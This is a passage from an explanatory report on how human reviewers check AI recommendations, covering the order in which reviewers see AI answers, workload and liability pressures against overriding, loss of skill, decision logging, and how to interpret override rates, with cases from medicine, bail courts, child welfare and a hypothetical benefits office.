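The 12.5-point gap is also imprecise. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spread, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The change in the gap between blocks was statistically significant, but the groups performed about equally over all four blocks. The experiment is stronger evidence that judging first can fail to protect people than that it makes them perform worse.

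### What happens after a mismatch

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes down to how good the reviewer is alone, how good the AI is, and what the reviewer does when the two differ. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide a model that connects them. Let h be the reviewer's unaided accuracy and a the AI's. Let g be the chance that a reviewer who is wrong switches to the AI's right answer, and b the chance that a reviewer who is right switches to its wrong one. For yes-or-no decisions where the two make unrelated mistakes, seeing the AI's answer second changes the reviewer's accuracy by

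(1 − h)ag − h(1 − a)b.

The first term counts the wrong answers that reviewers correct because of the AI, and the second counts the right answers that they change to wrong ones. In the last heart-sound block a was zero, so the AI could only make answers worse. In the teammate trial the AI outperformed the clinicians, so it could help them correct many answers. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed their answers, so the AI's accuracy made little difference to their results.

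Judging first tends to lower both g and b compared with seeing the AI's answer first. That should help when the AI is often wrong and the reviewer is skilled, and hurt when the AI is nearly always right. The trainee teachers, who received misleading advice half the time, and the physicians in the teammate trial fit this pattern. The last heart-sound block doesn't, because b should have mattered most there. Perhaps recording an answer first made each conflict with a supposedly excellent AI more obvious, which damaged confidence more, but the experiment didn't test this.

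Berger and colleagues also compared two ways of settling a mismatch between a person's judgement and the AI's, using more than 41,000 judgements from ten earlier datasets. When the first person decided, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the mismatches where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. A second person who judged the case without AI sided with the AI in 71% of the mismatches where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, perhaps because people and AI often find the same cases hard.

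Using a second person raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, mainly because the AI was right 77% of the time. But on cases the AI got wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower than when people received the advice and decided for themselves. An office that wants the fewest errors overall would favour the second person, but might not if it added review to catch a rare but disastrous AI error.

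Much depends on this step in the benefits office, where the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Suppose a reviewer working alone decides 90% of claims correctly, including 90% of those the AI gets wrong.

| Who settles a mismatch | AI errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer, switching at the average rates above | 36 | 63 | 77 |
| A second reviewer, siding with the AI at the average rates above | 21 | 28 | 57 |
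| A second reviewer who is also 90% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes | 41 | 10 | 19 |

The first two arrangements leave more errors than the AI alone. Reviewers might well defer more often to an AI that is right 95% of the time than to the weaker systems these averages come from. To match the AI's error rate in the first row, they would have to accept the AI's correct answer in about 62% of the mismatches where they were wrong, instead of 34%. Requiring reviewers to recheck the disputed document after every mismatch could help, since they would need a reason to prefer either answer.

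The last row is probably too optimistic, because two caseworkers with the same training will share some mistakes. Also, Berger and colleagues recombined judgements people had already made, so nobody has shown how reviewers behave when they know a colleague will settle any disagreement.

### A working design and its cost in time

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool built at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for evaluating documents such as research papers and grant proposals. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before the tool reveals the AI's. It then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, reviewers see the AI's justification, excerpts from the document and the relevant policy clause. They can flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs their actions.

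Unlike the heart-sound experiment, this design gives reviewers something to check when a disagreement arises. Zhang and colleagues say reviewers can verify the AI's claims without redoing the whole evaluation, but by then reviewers have already done their own. The demonstration was a simulated review of one paper and did not measure reviewers' accuracy or how long they took.

Estimates of the extra time vary. The veterinary radiologists took about three minutes per image in either order. In the teammate trial, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the clinician did. Excluding six people who had not followed the instructions raised the clinician-first average to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than with the AI first. If judging first added 15% to a 20-minute check, the benefits office could review about 325 claims a week instead of 375.

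Judging before seeing the AI's answer adds more time when the AI's work makes checking much faster. A reviewer who follows the AI's links to the right passages might finish in 12 minutes, while deciding the claim from scratch could take 20. The office could save some of that time by showing the extracted payments and their sources but hiding the total and the recommendation. The reviewer would still depend on the AI to have found the right documents.

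Adding a second reviewer takes still more staff time. In the data used by Berger and colleagues, between 22% and 49% of cases needed one. At those rates, and at 20 minutes per judgement, the office could process only about 250 to 310 claims a week.

### When to use each order

Judging before seeing the AI's answer suits decisions where a wrong recommendation would do serious harm and the reviewer can reach a good answer alone, such as a refusal that could make a family lose its home. The AI should save its answer before the reviewer judges the case, and reviewers should know its recent error rate on similar cases as well as its score before launch. The office also needs to track how often reviewers' first answers differ from the AI's recommendations across the whole team, because a single reviewer may blame their own judgment when the AI is failing. The stored first answers are also blind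 reviews, so they can help measure the AI's influence.

People affected by a decision may also prefer that the reviewer judge before seeing the AI's answer. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people who read about a fictional consultation were averse to a doctor using diagnostic AI, unless the doctor consulted it only after making an assessment.

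Having reviewers judge separately from the AI, with a second reviewer to settle mismatches, works best when the decision has a few clear options and the reviewers are competent. The second reviewers should be the most experienced people, since they see only the disputed cases. The method works badly when reviewers do little better than chance. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI more often.

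Showing the AI's answer first is reasonable when a reviewer can check it much faster than they could produce their own, as with a figure linked to a line in a bank statement. It also makes sense when the AI is clearly more accurate than the reviewers and its mistakes are easy to correct. With a coding agent there may be no alternative, since a reviewer can't write the whole change first. They could still note which files the change should touch before opening it.

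Showing the AI's answer only on request suits experts who make the decision themselves and want a reference to consult. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer, they asked for it in 26.5% of trials, and their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw it. Not seeing the advice made them less likely to give the same wrong answer as the AI, but they also missed correct advice. At a review point, showing answers only on request could also leave most recommendations unexamined.

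A forced delay is the easiest option to add to an existing screen and may be worth trying where recording a first answer is impractical. A 30-second delay on each of 375 claims would take about three hours of the office's week, and reviewers could easily spend that time on something other than the claim, such as email.

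## Time, skill, authority and the consequences of disagreeing

A benefits reviewer can find the savings transfer, work out that the claimant qualifies, and still confirm the refusal. Suppose each of the office's five reviewers has a target of 75 claims a week, which fills their 25 hours at 20 minutes a claim. Every override also requires a ten-minute form. A reviewer who overrides six recommendations in a week spends an hour on forms and finishes three claims short. A colleague who does the same checks but confirms the six wrong recommendations meets the target, and one who skips the checks easily exceeds it, so the reviewer who caught the errors appears slowest on the manager's chart.

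### Unequal paperwork at the Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what officials should consider doing next. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, says that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. EIN, an immigration law information service, cites the Guardian's report that officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons.

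*Decision notice* (2024), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out the Home Office's position in a freedom of information case. The department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. An official who accepts a recommendation must still enter the action in a separate casework system before anything happens. The department also said that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

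The Commissioner accepted this account. But the case was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and the notice relies on the department's explanations and user guides. It contains no figures on how often officials reject recommendations. The extra step after an acceptance may reduce the imbalance in effort. But an office with no target for acceptances can still have a target for completed cases, which would discourage rejections if they take longer.

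Privacy International later complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used in reviews of electronic monitoring. In Privacy International's announcement, lawyers for affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant. Both statements could be true, because an official can study a file without recording why they accepted its recommendation. Greenberg reports in the technology site DIGIT that the ICO will investigate.

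### Targets and managers at naviHealth

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Case managers ran the algorithm, gathered the medical records and recommended either more care or an end to payment. A physician reviewer at the company made the final decision.

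*Finalist*, a collection of Ross and Herman's (2023) reporting for the health news site STAT, describes internal documents that set a target for case managers. In 2022, they had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the number of days the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the company narrowed this to less than 1%.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a predicted stay of 17 days, their combined stays could run about 4.6 days over the prediction. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the predicted discharge date. An extension that long would be more than three times the 4.6-day allowance, so the case manager would miss the target unless other patients left early.

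Former employees said managers resisted longer stays and questioned whether staff who kept requesting them needed retraining. Amber Lynch, a case manager, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week and said it was impossible to process every case properly.

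Case managers could still recommend more care, but the physician could overrule them. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept doing so, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company trains its physicians to read every document in a case and was unaware of the complaint.

UnitedHealth disputes that naviHealth encouraged staff to use the tool to deny care. It says that physicians based their decisions on Medicare's coverage rules, and that the 1% target was one of several measures and never applied to an individual patient's care. But a target for an average still puts pressure on staff in the cases that raise the average.

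The internal documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of its effect comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Case managers' figures rose above 1% in the summer of 2023, so they evidently did not always comply. Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

Two families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from their complaint. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those who did won. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. If both figures are right, the company saw a successful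 appeal for only about one denial in 550.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* reports that these include records of whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement. Two months later, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. The central allegations remain unproven. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit.

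### Who gets the blame

A reviewer with plenty of time and a supportive manager may still worry about the consequences of a wrong override. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how potential jurors would react, in experiments published in NEJM AI in 2025. In the experiments, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the AI's role varied.

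*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when a radiologist wrongly disagreed with an AI that had flagged an abnormality, 72.9% of study participants sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% did in a cancer case. When the AI had missed the abnormality too, the figures were 50.0% and 63.5%, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. In a summary of the research, Xi and Shroff (2025) add that the radiologist was no better protected when the AI agreed than when no AI was used.

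Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. In the brain bleed case, telling them that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. Other participants read that the AI had also missed the bleed. When they were told that 1% of the scans it cleared contained an abnormality, about a third sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told the rate, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

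An organisation that records its AI's error rate for each type of case could help a reviewer defend a reasonable override. But a very low false alarm rate might make the same override look worse.

The participants read short summaries and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. The radiologist was also wrong in every version, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy. Bernstein worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering more scans and follow-up tests.

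In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) were concerned about legal exposure when they overrode the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as probable cancer. To override the AI, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable for the delay if the AI was right.

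Overriding the AI doesn't always look worse than following it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), 2,808 people judged a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, with or against the AI's advice. American participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale.

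| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating for either dose by about 0.4 points. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose (5.03) was rated about as reasonable as one who followed that advice (5.16). The doctor who departed from both the AI and standard care received the lowest rating, and German physicians also rated that doctor lowest. In the benefits office, a reviewer could probably defend an override more easily if it followed a written rule, such as the rule that savings transfers are not income.

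Reviewers can also reduce their risk of being held liable by recording a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overrode a correct AI warning of a brain bleed, and whose patient suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the warning, although the patient's injury was the same.

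In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It wants vendors held responsible, along with hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. If such a law protected doctors who followed the AI but not those who overrode it, doctors would have one more reason to approve the AI's output.

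Contracts can also put the blame on the reviewer. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

### Training and loss of skill

Reviewers who feel free to disagree still need to know when to do so. Trainers can teach this by having them practise on recommendations that the trainers know are wrong. In 2008, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated fault-finder. Participants whose training included failures of the fault-finder later checked more of its diagnoses before acting on them. But the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking, and a small laboratory experiment can't show how long the effect would last in an office.

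Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) also recommends simulation training, along with checklists for evaluating AI output. The benefits office could build exercises from its own past mistakes, including the savings transfer. The exercises should also include many correct recommendations, because reviewers who practise mostly on errors may start to override correct ones.

General knowledge about AI seems to offer less protection. Bad advice still misled the physicians trained in AI in the Qazi trial. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

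Experience helps only partly, as the Dratsch experiment with radiologists showed. Requarth also cites a study of 50 mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. In another study, a listing price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as it did students', though the agents largely denied this and the students admitted it.

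Reviewers may also lose skill if they work with AI every day. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish endoscopy centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI polyp detector and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were about 31% lower.

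The obvious interpretation is that endoscopists had come to depend on the AI, but there are good reasons to be cautious:

- The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the drop.
- The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Endoscopists may simply have been busier or more tired.
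- In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. That is also below the original 28.4%, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.
- Three months is a short time for such experienced people to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention when the AI was off.

The study is a reason to watch for loss of skill, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether it lasts. It also didn't test whether endoscopists became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, although someone who finds fewer adenomas alone would probably also find fewer of those the AI misses. The benefits office could have each reviewer decide four claims a week without AI. This would take the team nearly seven hours a week, but it would keep reviewers in practice and show whether their unaided accuracy was falling.

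### Making disagreement less costly

The easiest fix for unequal paperwork is to require the same short reason for every decision, such as which document settled the claim. If this took a minute per claim, the office could check about 357 claims a week instead of 375. If it skipped the least risky claims, it would probably miss at most one more error a week. Reviewers might paste the same sentence into every approval, so someone would have to read a sample of the reasons. Requiring no reasons would save time, but the office would lose clues about where the AI goes wrong.

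To protect reviewers' time, a manager has to set a workload that allows a real check. If each claim takes 20 minutes, having a person check all 1,000 would require 13 or 14 reviewers instead of five. The time allowance should be an average, since some claims take five minutes and others an hour, and it should include the time an override takes. In the example at the start of this section, crediting ten minutes for each override would remove the penalty for disagreeing, but a much larger credit would reward needless overrides.

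A second reviewer can catch mistakes and share responsibility, but checking only the overrides would discourage people from making them. The office's 375 checks would produce about 33 overrides a week, and reviewing all of them again would take 11 hours. Checking the same number of approvals as well would bring the total to 22 hours, nearly one reviewer's whole week. naviHealth already had a second person, the physician, who made every final decision. A second reviewer is of little use if that person doesn't read the file or has a reason to side with the algorithm.

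Reviewers also need somewhere to take a disagreement. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants wanted to discuss their work with other people overseeing the AI. That could work for ordinary doubts, but a dispute with a manager should go to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the target. A manager who restores the AI's refusal should write down why and be named as the decision-maker. Some laws require organisations to give reviewers real authority as well as the necessary competence. Escalation causes delays, which can be serious for a family waiting for rent support, and some reviewers may use it to avoid hard decisions.

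Finally, reviewers need to find out what happened after they decided. naviHealth staff said they didn't always know how patients fared after discharge. Johns Hopkins Medicine recommends tracking outcomes and sharing the results with doctors. Appeals alone give poor feedback because people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to appeal, and many people who are wrongly refused one don't appeal. The office would have to recheck a random selection of approvals and overrides and tell reviewers the results.

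Those results would be too few to rank individual reviewers fairly. A reviewer who overrides six recommendations a week would need about two months to reach 50 overrides, and luck would still account for much of the difference between colleagues. If managers used the results to penalise each mistaken override, reviewers would again have a reason to approve recommendations they doubted.

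## Recording decisions and reading the override rate

If the benefits system stores only the final decision on each claim, nobody can later tell whether the AI recommended an award or a reviewer granted it after the AI recommended refusal. The office needs a fuller record to give reviewers useful feedback. For the rent claim with the savings transfer, that record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
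|---|---|
| Recommendation and model version | Refuse; income £1,740; confidence 96%; version 4.2 |
| What the screen showed | Bank statement with two linked payments; "Could not read: photo of savings statement" |
| What the reviewer opened | Bank statement, 3 minutes; photo, 1 minute |
| First judgement, if any | Award |
| Final decision | Award £310 a month |
| Reason | "£600 came from her own savings", linked to the payment |
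| Time spent | 14 minutes of activity; file open for 55 minutes |
| Later outcome | Income confirmed at six-month check |

The office should save what the screen showed at the time, because it may be impossible to rebuild later. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score for each call, and a fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how workers reacted to the wrong scores. The researchers could recalculate the correct scores afterwards but could not reproduce the fault, so the study was possible only because the wrong scores had been recorded.

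The log should also include what the reviewer chose instead of the recommendation. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a record for clinical AI that covers the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response and action, and the patient's later outcome. If a doctor rejects a recommendation to start a heart drug, recording that the doctor referred the patient to a cardiologist instead gives a clue to the reason, which the rejection alone does not.

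Logs can be incomplete. In *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, researchers checked the recorded override history of 65 drug alerts by hand against the patients' charts. The two matched for 88% of the alerts, and mismatches arose because some alerts did not appear in the charts.

A list of opened documents is also weak evidence that someone examined them properly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident, and a log of their work would have shown plenty of activity, but they missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

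### When an edit counts as an override

Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) sets out a draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents share. When a reviewer approves an edited version of an agent's draft, the record keeps the original, a structured list of the changes, the result, the reviewer's name and reason, the relevant policies and the time. An optional field called `intent_preserved` distinguishes two kinds of edit that would otherwise look the same in the log. It is true if the reviewer refined the wording of the same decision and false if they substituted a different one.

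CHAP calls both kinds of edit an override, so the benefits office would have to count only the edits marked false. Suppose that out of 1,000 recommendations a week, reviewers polish the wording of 150 and change the substance of 50. Counting every edit gives an override rate of 20%, while counting only changes of substance gives 5%.

The protocol leaves users to decide where refining ends and overriding begins. In its example, a reviewer edits a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The reviewer makes the tone warmer and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit. The record marks the intent as preserved, although the customer may now receive money that the draft did not mention. The benefits office could adopt a stricter rule that treats any change to who gets money, how much or when as an override.

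Postponements need a separate category from rejections. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. In nearly nine out of ten of those overrides, the user postponed the decision without rejecting the advice, by choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient".

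### What an override rate is made of

As before, let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Out of N recommendations, Np are wrong and the reviewer overrides Npd of them. The other N(1 − p) are right, and the reviewer overrides N(1 − p)f of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

override rate = pd + (1 − p)f.

Many combinations of d and f produce the same override rate. Reviewer A below is the benefits reviewer from the original example, and Reviewer B handles the same 1,000 claims.

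| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 10 of 950 | 48 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 4% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Override precision | 80% | 4% |
| Errors left | 20 | 96 |

The AI alone would have left 50 errors. A's review leaves 30 fewer, and B's leaves 46 more. B caught about as many errors as overturning 50 claims at random would have, which is two or three.

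For yes-or-no decisions, the net number of errors a reviewer removes is the number of overrides × (2 × override precision − 1). For A that is 50 × 0.6 = 30, and for B it is 50 × −0.92 = −46, meaning 46 errors added. At a given override precision, the reviewer's effect, good or bad, grows in proportion to the number of overrides.

As with the Polish clerks, the override rate and the AI's error rate set only an upper limit on the detection rate. To estimate the detection rate itself, the office also needs the override precision. It can estimate the AI's error rate by having someone independently recheck a sample of all recommendations, and the override precision by having them recheck a sample of overrides. The detection rate is then the override rate × override precision ÷ AI error rate. For A, that is 5% × 80% ÷ 5%, or 80%.

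### Skill and willingness to override

Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to oversight, calling a reviewer's skill at detecting errors *sensitivity* and their readiness to report them *response bias*.

The measure d′ is based on a model in which each file raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who overrides the recommendation when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations tend to raise more suspicion than right ones, but the levels overlap. d′ is the difference between the average suspicion for wrong and for right recommendations, in units of the spread within each group. It is about 3.1 for reviewer A and −0.1 for reviewer B, who does slightly worse than chance.

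A reviewer can move the threshold without becoming better or worse at spotting errors. In this table, reviewer A's d′ stays at about 3.1.

| Suspicion needed to override | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than before | 30 | 2 | 3.2% | 22 |
| As before | 40 | 10 | 5.0% | 20 |
| Less than before | 47 | 47 | 9.4% | 50 |

In the last row, A catches nearly every error but does no better overall than the AI alone. That threshold could still be the best one if a missed error did far more harm than a needless override.

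A low d′ and a high threshold need different remedies. Gaube and colleagues list badly designed screens, too little time and gaps in training among the reasons people miss signs of a problem. Fixing these should raise d′. Extra paperwork for overrides, or fear of blame, would mainly raise the threshold.

Neither measure is precise for one reviewer over a short period. With only 50 wrong recommendations, A's true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The calculation also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which can depend on values as well as facts. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

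### Workers who resisted a faulty score

The fault in Allegheny County's tool gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff handle wrong scores in real cases. Hotline workers decided which reports of possible child abuse or neglect needed an investigation. The tool rated each call from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

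Workers sent 66% of the labelled calls for investigation, so they overrode the label about a third of the time. They sent 57% of the calls that were labelled only because of the fault.

Workers responded more strongly to scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest this was good judgement. Within the same range of displayed scores, social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others.

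De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look up the correct information in the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't show how much either contributed.

The evidence has some limits. The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, not the child's true risk. Workers also had good reasons to depart from correct scores, since they had to consider more than the score. They still investigated more than half of the calls that the fault had labelled, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

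### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did much worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge decided. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

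A judge may override the algorithm simply because they want to release more people than its designers did. To control for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how often the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest would have missed a court date or been arrested again.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm on this test, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

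The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups are real counterparts of reviewers A and B, and they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

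These results assume that a judge's only proper aim is to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. That city's law sets this as the only aim, and the researchers found similar results when they looked at each type of misconduct separately.

The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast with Allegheny. A hotline worker could look up a record and find a miscount, but a judge had no way to check whether a defendant would return to court. The judges also generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A benefits reviewer may face both kinds of task, such as checking a claimant's income and predicting the course of an illness.

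Judges in other courts also override recommendations often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the other 30% of decisions were better than what the tool recommended.

### Alerts that almost everyone overrides

Hospitals have studied overrides for about two decades, mostly of alerts that warn about a drug someone is ordering. These alerts usually follow fixed rules, but the person who sees one must accept or override it, much like a reviewer of AI output. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

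*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Most of the alerts seem to have been of little use, since only 9.7% were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert.

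The prescribers may still have dismissed alerts by reflex, as Masud and colleagues acknowledge. They overrode 98.8% of alerts for drugs the hospital had no record of giving the patient, and 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Someone who weighed each alert would probably have accepted more of these. Poor alerts may cause both patterns, since people who see needless warnings all day get used to closing them.

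Prescribers treat some better-targeted alerts differently. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 37% of these alerts.

The override rate also depends on how hard the software makes it to proceed despite a flag. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at its mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so enforcement may not explain all of the difference.

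If overrides in the benefits office suddenly rise, it makes sense to check the AI first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant to make staff check a patient's medicines on admission to hospital but also went off when an outpatient provider opened the patient's record.

### Time per case

Very short review times are the most informative, because nobody can check a file faster than they can read it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers approved the output of military targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds, and used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. A thorough check is impossible in 20 seconds, or in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial.

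*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision. But the median can hide a lot of skipping. A reviewer who spends 25 minutes on 60% of claims and ten seconds on the rest has a median of 25 minutes. The office would learn more from the share of claims that each reviewer approved faster than anyone could read the documents.

A long review time is weak evidence that the review was effective, because the reviewer may have stepped away with the file open or, like the people overseeing the coding agent, run checks that could not find the fault. A fast approval can be legitimate if the claim is simple and the screen links directly to the document needed to check it.

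### Written reasons

Written reasons can show whether the AI needs fixing or something else does. Singh and colleagues distinguish five sources of overrides, which translate to the benefits office as follows:

- **Context:** the reviewer knows something the AI does not, such as that the claimant's partner has moved out.
- **Judgement:** the reviewer has the same facts as the AI but reaches a different conclusion.
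- **Workflow:** the reviewer agrees but can't act yet, perhaps because there is no time to call the claimant.
- **Protocol:** a local rule takes precedence over the recommendation.
- **Capability:** the reviewer isn't confident about carrying out the recommendation, such as an award based on complicated self-employed earnings, and chooses something safer.

The office could make the AI worse if it treated every override as a sign that the AI was wrong. Singh and colleagues imagine 35 of 50 doctors declining to start a recommended heart drug because they have never prescribed it. These doctors need training, but a system that learned from their refusals would stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests of their framework.

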